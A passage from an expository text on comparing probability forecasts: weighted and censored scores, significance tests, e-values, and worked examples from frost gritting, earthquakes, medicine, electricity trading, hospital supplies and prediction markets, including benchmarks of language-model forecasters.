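This works like the weighting of decision thresholds for a yes/no event, but the weights apply to temperatures instead of cost–loss ratios. If all the weight is on 0°C, the result is the Brier score for frost.

Weights can reverse a ranking, as they did for Patton's stock-return forecasts. Du's narrow forecast has the better expected CRPS overall, but the wide forecast is better if only temperatures within half a degree of the centre count. It then exceeds the best possible score by 0.003, compared with 0.0095 for the narrow one. The narrow forecast gains its overall advantage at temperatures more than about 0.9° from the centre. A difference in weighted CRPS is therefore useful to someone whose critical temperature lies in the chosen range, but it may mislead anyone else.

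Calculating the log score only on days when the outcome falls in the range of interest would be simpler but improper. If the true chance of a temperature above 18° is 10%, a forecaster could improve this score by putting all the probability above 18°, because the score ignores the other 90% of days.

One remedy is to rescale each forecast so that its probabilities within the range add up to 1, and then compare only the shapes there. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that such scores can't distinguish two forecasts that are proportional to each other within the range. If one forecast gives temperatures above 18° a total probability of 1% and another gives them 10%, but the shapes above 18° match, the two get the same score, even though the person on the terrace would want to know which total was right.

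de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, correct this by grouping all outcomes outside the range into a single category, which statisticians call censoring. The forecast keeps its full detail inside the range and its total probability outside it, and the scorer then applies the original score. For the log score, this means using the density if the outcome is inside the range, and the total probability outside if it is not.

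They illustrate the method with a vase that holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball, and the other colours do not matter to him. He believes the vase holds one silver ball, four orange and one blue, while Pam believes it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's expected log score is 0.29 bits better, mainly because Jim is wrong about the blue balls. If orange and blue become one category, Jim's expected score is 0.10 bits better, because his probability of winning is correct.

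For a range with only one boundary, such as everything above 18°, the threshold-weighted CRPS is the same as the censored version, but the two differ for a range with two boundaries. Suppose a central bank wants to score forecasts of inflation between 1% and 3%. Two forecasts each spread 60% of their probability evenly over that range, but the first puts the other 40% below 1% and the second puts it above 3%. If inflation turns out to be 4%, the weighted CRPS is 1.04 percentage points for the first and 0.24 for the second, although the forecasts are identical within the range. De Punder and colleagues consider this a fault, because the score depends on details that the user has declared irrelevant. Their censored version moves the outside probability to the two boundaries in proportions that the user fixes in advance, so these forecasts would get the same score.

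A real central bank would probably not want them to tie, since inflation that is too high and inflation that is too low call for opposite responses. De Punder and colleagues acknowledge that scores that use such additional information can have merit. Their correction suits a user who does not care what happens outside the range, like Jim with the orange and blue balls. A user who needs to know which side the outcome fell on could keep the threshold-weighted CRPS, or use separate categories for "below" and "above".

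Weighted scores can also depend on scale. When forecasts of extreme rainfall are compared at several sites, the sites with the heaviest rain may dominate the average, even if the score is restricted to extremes. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) develops a scaled version of the weighted CRPS to address this. The scaled version is better suited to comparing how well models describe extremes at different sites than to adding up flood damage, because damage may be far greater where the most rain falls.

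## Whether a score difference is larger than chance

The road manager has one winter of results, and another winter could have given a different score difference. To judge how different, she needs the nightly differences as well as their average. If there are N independent cases and the differences between the two forecasts' scores have a standard deviation of s, the average difference has a standard error of

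s / √N.

The standard error is roughly how far the observed average score difference tends to fall from the long-run average. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, provided there are plenty of cases and no single case dominates. Intervals calculated this way contain the long-run average 95% of the time. A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if the interval excludes zero. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) develops confidence intervals as an alternative to tests of equal performance. Intervals are usually more helpful to a user than tests because they also show how large the difference might be.

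Suppose the manager had suspected before last winter that frost occurred on only 60% of the nights when the free service forecast 80%. She could have scored the original and corrected forecasts every night. They differed only on the 40 nights when the service forecast 80%, where the corrected forecast scored 0.12 worse on each of the 24 frosty nights and 0.28 better on each of the 16 mild ones. Its average lead over all 100 nights was 0.016. The standard deviation of the nightly differences is about 0.126, so the standard error is 0.0126 and the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.041. Because the interval includes zero, one winter is not enough to show that the correction helps.

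The firm's lead over the free service was 0.08 bits. If its nightly differences had a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the interval would run from −0.02 to 0.18, which includes zero. The likelihood ratio of 256 for the same winter does not show whether the firm's lead would last, although it looks more decisive.

### Why both forecasts should face the same nights

Scores vary a lot from night to night, mostly because some nights are harder to forecast than others. The free service's nightly Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.28, and the corrected version's have one of 0.21. If the manager had scored each version on a different set of 100 nights, the standard error of the difference would have been

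√(0.28² + 0.21²) / √100 = 0.035,

almost three times as large as before. On the same nights, much of the variation cancels. For example, frost came on six nights when both versions gave it a 10% chance, which cost each of them 0.81 a night and had no effect on the difference. Pairing removes 87% of the variance here, so an unpaired comparison would need nearly eight times as many nights to be as precise.

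Readers who compare two separate confidence intervals lose this advantage. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores people and AI systems on the same questions, gave superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) a Brier score of 0.076, with an interval from 0.067 to 0.086. The general public scored 0.096, with an interval from 0.086 to 0.105. The paired comparison gave a p-value below 0.001, even though the intervals touch. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the forecasters were equally good.

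### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose one forecast is truly better by 0.05 bits per case, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The gap equals 1.96 standard errors when

N = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 384.

With 384 cases, however, the comparison has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance, because the observed gap will fall below the true one half the time. An 80% chance (80% power) requires enough cases to make the true gap about 2.8 standard errors. That takes 784 cases, or almost eight winters of 100 nights.

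| True gap, bits | Cases for the gap to equal 1.96 standard errors | Cases for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 24 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 96 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 384 | 784 |
| 0.01 | 9,604 | 19,600 |

The table keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 bits, but it usually shrinks as two forecasts become more alike. For the Brier score, we can calculate both quantities. If one forecaster gives the true probability q and another is wrong by e, the expected gap is e² and the standard deviation is 2e√(q(1 − q)). The number of cases for 80% power is then about

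31 × q(1 − q) / e².

If the true chance of frost is 30% every night, it takes about 660 nights to detect an error of 10 percentage points and about 2,600 to detect one of 5 points.

Small samples also exaggerate the gaps that reach significance. With a true gap of 0.05 bits and only 100 cases, the standard error is 0.05, so a lead must be at least 0.098 bits to be significant. A lead that large occurs about one time in six and is at least 1.96 times the true gap. If only the firms with significant leads advertise them, the manager should expect those leads to shrink the following winter.

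### Overlapping and related cases

Consecutive nights often have similar weather, so a forecast that does well one night may do well the next for the same reason. If the score differences on consecutive nights have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional night between them, 100 nights provide only as much evidence as about 33 independent ones.

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test in 1995 that allows for this. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes it as still the standard way to compare two methods. It divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the covariances between cases. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, gives the version for forecasts made h steps ahead:

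DM = average difference / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γ₍h−1₎) / N],

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k cases apart. Analysts compare the result with ±1.96. The covariances matter even if the underlying events are independent, because forecasts made a year ahead in January and February share eleven months of unforeseen events. A common small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by

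√[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N].

For 60 monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead, this reduces it by 19%.

The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error. An analyst draws N cases at random from the record, allowing repeats, recalculates the average difference, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original average is. Drawing cases one at a time assumes that they are independent, so the analyst should draw blocks of consecutive nights for weather and whole groups of related questions for a tournament. If 100 questions come in groups of five about the same event, and differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 33 independent questions.

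Even when the average score difference is significant, which forecast is better can also vary with conditions. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's 2006 test can be used to check whether the score difference depends on something known when the forecast was made. For example, the manager could test whether the firm's lead depends on the cloud cover at dusk. If it does, she might use the firm on some nights and the free service on others.

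### When one rare event decides the result

Suppose an event has a 1% chance each day. One forecaster says 1% and a rival says 0.1%. On each day without the event, the rival's log score is better by log₂(0.999/0.99) = 0.013 bits. When the event happens, the rival's score is worse by log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, which cancels the lead from 254 days without the event.

The forecaster who says 1% is better by 0.020 bits a day in the long run. But the event has a 13% chance of not happening in the first 200 days, and if it doesn't, the rival leads by the same amount every day. The standard deviation and standard error of the daily differences are then both zero, which makes the worse forecaster's lead look certain, even though a single event on day 201 would reverse the ranking. The bootstrap gives the same false certainty because it can only redraw days already in the record.

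Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that this is a general problem with forecasts of extremes. When two forecasters give ranges that should contain the outcome 99% of the time, the difference in their scores is known in advance unless the outcome falls outside one of the ranges. The real sample size is therefore the number of such misses, which is only a little over a hundred in ten thousand cases. For 97.5% forecasts of stock-market losses, there are about six misses in 250 trading days.

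When misses are scarce, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the forecaster who allows for less risk, regardless of which forecaster is better. Coelho compared models of losses on seven stock indices in 250-day windows. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one. The usual small-sample corrections did not solve the problem, but a bootstrap that recalculates the standard error in every resample largely did. Readers can get a useful warning without the bootstrap by counting the misses.

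### Earthquake forecasts

Seismologists face an extreme version of this problem. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability runs experiments in which models forecast the chance of an earthquake in each of thousands of small areas. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) calculated how often such an experiment could distinguish two forecasts.

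In the simplest case that Serafini and colleagues consider, 10,000 areas have the same chance of an earthquake. One forecast puts that chance at 0.1% and the other at a third of that, so the expected numbers of areas with earthquakes are about 10 and 3.3. The score difference depends only on how many areas actually have earthquakes. The researchers used that number to calculate an exact 95% interval for the true chance, which they converted into an interval for the score difference. Under the Brier score, an analyst can prefer the higher forecast if more than 12 areas have earthquakes and the lower one if fewer than 2 do. A count from 2 to 12 supports no preference.

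| True chance and score | No preference | Correct preference | Wrong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1%, log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.033%, Brier or log | 85% | 15% | Almost 0 |

The most likely result is therefore no preference, even though one forecast is exactly right and the other is wrong by a factor of three. Serafini and colleagues consider this result useful because researchers learn from it that they need more data or that the models perform similarly. They also point out that researchers can calculate these probabilities before the experiment starts, and so avoid a test that is unlikely to be conclusive.

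The exact method does not work when the probability differs between areas. In simulations based on a five-year forecast for 8,993 areas of Italy, intervals of 1.96 standard errors were unreliable for the Brier score because a few areas dominated the differences. For the log score, the intervals contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time. The simulations left out the clustering of real earthquakes in space and time, for which Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold–Mariano test as a possible remedy. The test might deal with clustering, but Coelho's results suggest it would not solve the problem of having too few earthquakes.

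The Collaboratory had also used a score that more data could not rescue. In the parimutuel gambling score, forecasters bet against each other in every area. If p is a forecaster's probability and m is the average of everyone's, the forecaster receives p/m − 1 if an earthquake happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1 if not, so here a higher score is better. If the true chance is q, the expected reward is

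(p − m)(q − m) / (m(1 − m)).

When the average forecast m is higher than the true chance q, q − m is negative, and forecasters expect a larger reward the further they are below the average, even if their forecasts are below the true chance. Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.3%. The average is 0.15%, so the forecaster who says 0.05% expects twice the reward of the one who correctly says 0.1%.

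The gambling score is proper when two forecasters compete only against each other, because the expected reward has the same sign as the expected Brier lead. It is improper when there are three or more forecasters, or when each forecaster plays separately against a reference forecast. In the 10,000-area example, with a reference of 0.5% and a true chance of 0.1%, the score led to a significant preference for the wrong forecast 33% of the time and for the right forecast almost never. A confidence interval shows only how precisely an experiment has measured the expected score, so it does not correct for an improper score.

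### Checking the results as they arrive

The manager will probably look at the scores during the winter and may stop the trial once one service is clearly ahead. This invalidates an ordinary test, because each look is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 cases. An analyst who tested at the 5% level after 150, 300, 450 and 600 cases, and stopped at the first significant result, wrongly found a difference 12% of the time. With more looks, the error rate rose to as much as 15%.

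An alternative is a test based on betting. The manager starts with an imaginary £1 and bets each night against the claim that the free service is at least as good as its rival. The bets must be fair or unfavourable to her if the claim is true, so in that case her expected wealth never exceeds £1, and the chance that her wealth ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. She can check her wealth every night and reject the claim as soon as she has £20. Her wealth at any time is called an e-value.

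The free service's "80%" and the corrected 60% have the same expected Brier score if the true chance of frost is 70%. A suitable bet multiplies her money by 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 after a frosty night and by 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 after a mild one. Her expected wealth stays the same if the chance is 70% and falls if it is higher. Over last winter's 24 frosty and 16 mild nights, £1 would have grown to £2.47, which is weak evidence that the chance is below 70%. At the same rate, she would need more than three winters to reach £20.

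Being able to check the results at any time lowers a test's power. Henzi and Ziegel compared two methods of forecasting rain at Zurich airport five days ahead, with Brier scores of 0.156 and 0.165. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value below 0.0001, but the e-value was 15, below the 20 required at the 5% level. The e-value method is particularly weak in such cases because five-day forecasts overlap. In most of their comparisons, the two tests led to the same conclusion.

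Henzi and Ziegel test the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Rejecting it shows only that the other was better on at least one occasion. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. With enough data, an analyst would reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, though nobody should prefer this forecaster overall.

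Choe and Ramdas test which forecaster is better on average. They also provide a confidence sequence, a series of intervals over time with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to that time. The method doesn't assume that the weather or the forecasters stay the same. It requires a limit on the size of score differences, so it covers the Brier score but not the plain log score, for which they use a rescaled version. Coelho extends the approach to forecasts of extremes, where the scores have no fixed upper limit. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses e-values similarly, to decide when there is enough evidence to rank one language model above another.

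### Tournaments with many forecasters

Comparisons between people and AI systems now often show no significant difference. In the summer 2026 tournament that Wilson reports, the professionals' lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +6.5, so the results are compatible with either team having given about 6% more probability to what happened.

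The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind in comparisons with superforecasters. The institute calls these systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and says the results fit parity better than outperformance. A high p-value cannot establish parity, because a small or noisy sample could also produce one, though parity is a reasonable best guess. The comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024 and the questions have changed since then. That adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

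Some benchmarks are too small to show whether a slight difference in scores is more than chance. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which scores AI agents on prediction-market questions, reports that its 50-round evaluation has only marginal statistical power to distinguish forecasters whose scores differ by typical amounts.

On a large leaderboard, some differences will look significant by chance. *The copier line* compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they saw. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would still appear significantly better at the 95% level. In fact, 442 scored worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it.

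The same thing happens when someone tests only the winner. If the manager tried 20 firms that were no better than the free service, and their results were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one appeared significantly better. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, but this is too strict when the forecasts resemble each other. Wheatcroft proposes shuffling the outcomes among the cases many times and choosing the best model again after each shuffle. The p-value for the whole selection is the share of shuffles in which the best model does at least as well as the original winner did on the unshuffled outcomes. Shuffling the outcomes leaves the models' forecasts unchanged, so the test accounts for their similarity.

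### Significance and importance

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Choe and Ramdas compared probabilities from betting odds with those of the website FiveThirtyEight for 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019. The betting odds had the better Brier score, with an e-value of 2,979, but the interval for the difference was only 0.0006 to 0.0027. For users with evenly spread thresholds and £8,000 at risk, a difference of that size would save about £2 to £11 per decision.

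Deciding in advance how large a gap would matter can help to separate statistical significance from practical importance. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) set a threshold of practical interest of 0.001 in Brier score before testing combinations of language models' forecasts with forecasts from an outside source. Over 4,974 questions, its method improved the outside forecast's score from 0.0757 to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% with an interval from 1.80% to 4.90%. The lower end of that interval is a gain of about 0.0014 in Brier score, which is above the threshold. Several more flexible methods scored slightly better, but by less than 0.0002, and those differences were not significant. A threshold like this is a judgement about users in general, and a particular user gains nothing from a significant difference of any size if it would not change their decisions.

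A user may also have good reason to act on a lead in score that is not yet statistically significant. Jarman and Smith's *Distinguishing between Skill and Value in Hurricane Forecasting* tells the story of a statistician who supplies an underwriter with forecasts of destructive hurricanes. The underwriter bets on them immediately but promises to pay royalties only once the statistician can prove they have skill.

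One simulation uses an invented hurricane system in which the average number of storms rises and falls over a 24-year cycle. The forecaster knows the cycle but uses the wrong shape of probability distribution. In each of 2,048 simulated histories, a Kelly bettor uses the forecast every year at odds based on the long-run frequencies. More than 99% of the bettors had made a profit by year 40, but it took 128 years for 99% of them to have statistically significant evidence of the forecast's skill.

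The delay is shorter for a typical bettor, since about half had significant evidence after 16 years. More importantly, the forecasts in this simulation have skill by design. The simulation therefore shows what users lose by waiting when a forecast is good, but not what they lose by acting early on one that turns out to be useless, and they have to weigh both.

Whether to subscribe is another cost–loss problem for the road manager. Suppose the firm charges £2,000 a winter, and its forecasts would save her £8,000 if its lead is real and nothing if it is not. She should subscribe if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the lead is real. The p-value is not that probability, which also depends on how plausible the firm's method is and how many other firms she considered. She can subscribe for one winter, keep scoring both services and cancel if the lead disappears. A national weather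 service that would have to replace its whole forecasting system should ask for stronger evidence, because its decision would be more expensive to reverse.

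## Decisions in which both scores and gains were measured

Few studies report both how well forecasts scored and what users gained by acting on them. Most of these studies simulate the gains, and trials with real money are rarer. In a simulation, researchers take recorded forecasts and outcomes, apply a fixed decision rule, and add up what a user who followed it would have gained or lost. This leaves out users who ignore a forecast or act on it too late.

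NOAA found that the American ensemble was worth more than a single simulation to every user at three days ahead and beyond, and to not quite every user at one day ahead. The two systems needed about the same computing power. Ensemble users could act at whatever probability matched their costs, while users of the single simulation could only follow a yes-or-no forecast. NOAA reports no scores for this comparison but says the result agrees with earlier tests of probabilistic accuracy. It also acknowledges that the single simulation's value would have been higher if users had first used its past errors to turn its output into probabilities.

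### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors who use a risk model face a version of the cost–loss problem, because they treat patients whose risk is above a threshold θ. They often judge such models by net benefit, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) defines in a form equivalent to

net benefit = true positives − false positives × θ/(1 − θ),

with both counts expressed as shares of all patients. A true positive is a treated patient who needed treatment, and a false positive is one who did not. At a threshold of 12.5%, seven unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary one.

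The formula works equally well for gritting roads:

| Service | Frosty nights gritted | Mild nights gritted | Net benefit at 12.5% | Total expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free service | 24 | 16 | 0.217 | £88,000 |
| Road sensors | 30 | 70 | 0.200 | £100,000 |
| Satellite images | 30 | 45 | 0.236 | £75,000 |

A difference in net benefit multiplied by (1 − θ)L gives the saving per decision. The satellite service's lead of 0.0186 over the free service is worth £130 a night to the road manager, for whom (1 − θ)L is £7,000. For a user with the same L and a threshold of 50%, the multiplier would be £4,000. Because the multiplier depends on the threshold, differences in net benefit at different thresholds can't simply be added together. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows that net benefit and the loss behind the Brier score always rank the same model best at any one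 threshold, but that combining thresholds requires further assumptions.

Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score is inadequate for clinical use because only a narrow range of thresholds matters there. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* replies that one can average over only the relevant thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. Averaging this way moves the satellite service from last to first among the road services. Its Murphy curve has an average height of 0.113 over that range, compared with 0.135 for the free service and 0.175 for the sensor service.

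### Bidding for electricity

*Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (Nitka and Weron, 2023) simulates a trader with a battery that holds 2 megawatt-hours. Each day, the trader plans to buy in the hour of the next day with the lowest median price forecast and sell in the hour with the highest. The trader also takes a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price from the forecast distributions. At the 80% setting, for example, these limits are the 90th percentile for buying and the 10th for selling.

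The simulation covered 554 days of German prices, from June 2019 to December 2020. Nitka and Weron compared 12 ensembles, each combining several forecasts. Half used neural networks that assumed a bell curve, and half used networks with a more flexible distribution. For each set of forecasts, one ensemble weighted them equally and another used weights tuned to improve the CRPS.

The flexible ensembles had a better CRPS than the bell-curve ones. They also earned more in 27 of 30 comparisons, which cover six pairs of ensembles at five settings. Tuning the weights improved the CRPS only slightly, and it raised profits in just 16 of 30 comparisons. The ensemble with the best CRPS of all, significantly ahead of every other, used tuned weights. Its profits and those of its equally weighted counterpart were:

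| Setting | Tuned weights (best CRPS) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €11,924 | €12,210 |
| 60% | €12,138 | €12,225 |
| 70% | €11,995 | €12,115 |
| 80% | €11,931 | €11,922 |
| 90% | €10,911 | €10,409 |

A trader with perfect foresight would have earned €13,587. One who always bought at hour 3 and sold at hour 19, the best fixed hours in hindsight, would have earned €8,048. Forecasts were therefore valuable to the trader, but at the most profitable setting, the choice between these two ensembles changed earnings by only €87 over a year and a half.

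Nitka and Weron conclude that the profits do not justify the extra computation, which takes about 500 times as long, but the tuning still took less than 20 seconds on a laptop. The stronger objection is that the CRPS covers the whole distribution, while the trader uses only the median and two limits. The trader uses the median only to choose the hours, and would choose the same ones if every forecast were €5 too high.

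They suggest that equal weights earned more because they did better at the few lowest percentiles, which helped early in the pandemic. But the tuned weights earned more in all six pairs at the 90% setting, which uses the lowest selling limit. A likelier explanation is that the trader holds back when the worst case within the limits looks unprofitable. Tuning can narrow the forecasts, as it does in Nitka and Weron's worked example, and the trader would then hold back less often at the wide settings.

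### Dividing hospital supplies

A fixed budget can make some forecasting errors harmless. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) considers an official who must divide a limited medical supply among regions before knowing how much each will need. The best division under a given forecast gives every region the same forecast probability of having enough. The allocation score is the unmet need that results from this division, minus the part that even perfect foresight could not have prevented.

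In one example, a forecast puts the average need at 1 unit in one region and 4 in another, with the same shape of distribution for both. The best way to divide 10 units is then 2 and 8. If the actual needs are 1 and 10, the second region is 2 units short. One unit of that shortage was unavoidable, so the allocation score is 1. A forecast with averages of 2 and 8 leads to the same division and the same allocation score, although it predicts twice as much need. The CRPS would give the two forecasts different scores.

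Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They assumed that 15,000 units were available for the 50 states and Washington DC, and that each admission needed one. The table compares the results for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS:

| Forecast or rule | Weighted interval score | Avoidable unmet need |
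|---|---|---|
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 | 995 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 | 1,358 |
| CU-select | 133 | 669 |
| Main ensemble | 159 | 873 |
| Division by population | – | 865 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had a better interval score than CU-select but left twice as much avoidable need unmet. Its forecasts were closer to the actual numbers in many states, but allocations based on them gave too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which the interval score penalized heavily. The low forecasts did little harm here because the official had a fixed amount to give out.

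The two scores agreed better over 13 weeks than in the peak week. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 over the 13 weeks for the nine models with complete records, and about 0.3 in the peak week for ten models. Of the nine models, the one with the best average interval score, 67, left 526 units of avoidable unmet need per week. The main ensemble scored 70 and left 389. It was the only one of the nine to do better than dividing the supplies in proportion to population, which left 464.

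The allocations are hypothetical, since nobody distributed supplies this way, and the forecasters did not know they would be scored on them. Gerding and colleagues had to reconstruct full distributions from the 23 percentiles that forecasters had submitted for each state, and they acknowledge that scoring forecasts this way after the event is improper.

### Stocking a shop

A shop can usually order as much as it wants, so forecasts that are too high or too low everywhere cost it money. The two errors also have different costs. If running short by one unit costs nine times as much as having one left over, the shop should stock enough to meet demand with a probability of 90%. It then needs an accurate 90th percentile and has little use for the rest of the forecast.

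*Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) compared ways of choosing weights for combining forecasts, using retail data from the M5 forecasting competition. Weights chosen to minimize cost gave low costs but the worst score on a version of the CRPS for counts. Weights chosen to improve that score did badly on the amount of stock held. Methods that balanced the two aims had the best average ranks.

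The conflict is sometimes milder. *Streamlined Framework for Agile Forecasting Model Development towards Efficient Inventory Management* (2023) found that choosing models by standard accuracy measures gave a decent balance between holding little stock and meeting demand. But it warns that these measures do not show whether a model's forecasts tend to be too high or too low, which a clinic that must not run out of contraceptives, one of the paper's settings, would need to know.

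### Betting on an election

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price can serve as a probability forecast. It is also a decision threshold, because someone whose forecast is above the price should buy and someone whose forecast is below it should bet against the event.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election and simulated bets at the prices on Kalshi, a US exchange that supplied data for the study. On each day of the last month, an imaginary trader bought one contract on the side that the forecaster favoured compared with Kalshi. The returns are before fees:

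| Forecaster | Brier score, national race | Return | Brier score, battleground states | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | +73% | 0.167 | +49% |
| Betfair | 0.176 | +51% | 0.191 | −36% |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | +33% | 0.195 | −45% |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | – | 0.182 | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | −100% | 0.213 | −50% |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | −92% | 0.230 | −83% |

Every forecaster in the table that scored better than Kalshi made money, and every one that scored worse lost money. This agreement is partly arithmetic, because on any single question a forecast on the winning side of the price both wins its bet and has a better Brier score than the price. The table also contains far fewer independent tests than it seems to, because the national race was a single question repeated over 30 days, and Donald Trump won both that race and all seven battleground states.

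With more varied outcomes, average scores and returns can differ, because the score depends on how far the forecast was from the price and the return depends on the price paid. In 19 Senate races, FiveThirtyEight scored slightly worse than Kalshi, 0.094 against 0.090, but a trader following it would have earned 5%. The largest gain for a poll-based model came in 24 House districts, where FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241 and the trader would have earned 58%. Only $236,000 in total had been traded on those districts, so large bets would probably have moved the prices.

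### Language models at market prices

Prophet Arena, a benchmark for AI forecasters, ranks language models by both their Brier scores and their simulated returns. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, evaluated 23 models, counting variants, on 1,367 events from Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sport. Their rule spends $1 on every market, on the side where the model's probability is higher relative to the price. A return below $1 is a loss:

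| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (High) | 0.184 | $0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | $0.90 ± 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | $0.98 ± 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | $0.97 ± 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 ± 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | $0.88 ± 0.06 |

All 23 models lost money, including the one with a better Brier score than the market. The rank correlation between their Brier scores and returns was 0.15. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because the margins of error for the returns are wide.

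The betting rule also contributes, because the bet doesn't depend on how far the forecast is from the price. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an event has a true probability of 60% and a price of 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score (0.2625) than a forecast of 90% (0.33). But the 45% forecast leads to a bet against the event, which loses an average of 10 cents per contract, while the 90% forecast leads to a bet on it, which gains an average of 10 cents.

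Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, looked for a rule that reliably turns a better score into a profit. For the Brier score, their rule is to buy 2(p − q) contracts, where p is the forecast and q the price, with a negative number meaning a bet against the event. If the bets do not move the price, then on every question

profit = Brier lead over the price + (p − q)².

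The bettor makes the same purchase here as from the ticket seller whose rising fee made profit equal to the Brier lead, but pays no fee and so keeps an extra (p − q)². A bettor whose average score is better than the market's therefore always makes a profit, and one whose score is slightly worse may also profit. If the price is 50% and the forecast is 90%, the bettor's expected profit is positive when the true probability is above 50%, but their expected Brier score is better than the market's only when it is above 70%.

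Gu and colleagues applied several betting rules to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, using recorded buying and selling prices. The letters in the table mark different prompts for the same model:

| Model | Score lead over the market | Return, larger bets on larger disagreements | Return, equal bets | Return, one bet per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +39% | +9% | +9% |
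| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29% | +2% | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +26% | +6% | −33% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | +17% | +4% | −4% |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −0.0342 | +6% | −3% | −4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 | −7% | −4% | −17% |

The same forecasts can thus gain 29% or lose 19%, depending on the betting rule. The rule had less effect on the order of the models. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between score lead and return was 0.82 with larger bets on larger disagreements, and 0.71 with equal bets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also found, in a small preliminary test with a fixed forecaster, that changing how an agent chose, sized and limited its bets improved its results.

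Five of the 18 models scored significantly better than the market, and all five made significant profits under the proportional rule. The evidence that a model can profit while scoring worse than the market is weaker. GPT-5.5 (B) made a significant profit, but the interval for its average score difference from the market includes zero. No model had both a significantly worse average score than the market and a significant profit.

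Kelly betting wiped out 17 of the 18 bettors in this test, but this is weak evidence about Kelly's own rule, because the formula that Gu and colleagues print for the stake, |p − q|/(1 − q), is wrong for bets against an event. With a forecast p of 70% and a price q of 90%, it gives a stake of twice the bettor's wealth, while the correct Kelly stake is 22% of that wealth.

Returns can vary widely even when the betting rule and the score difference are fixed. Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters that beat the market's score by the same amount, and their returns under the proportional rule ranged from 38% to 49%. When all four trailed the market's score by the same amount, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%. The forecaster that stayed close to the market price lost the most. Because its disagreements with the market were so small, it had to be on the wrong side more often to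 trail by as much as the others.

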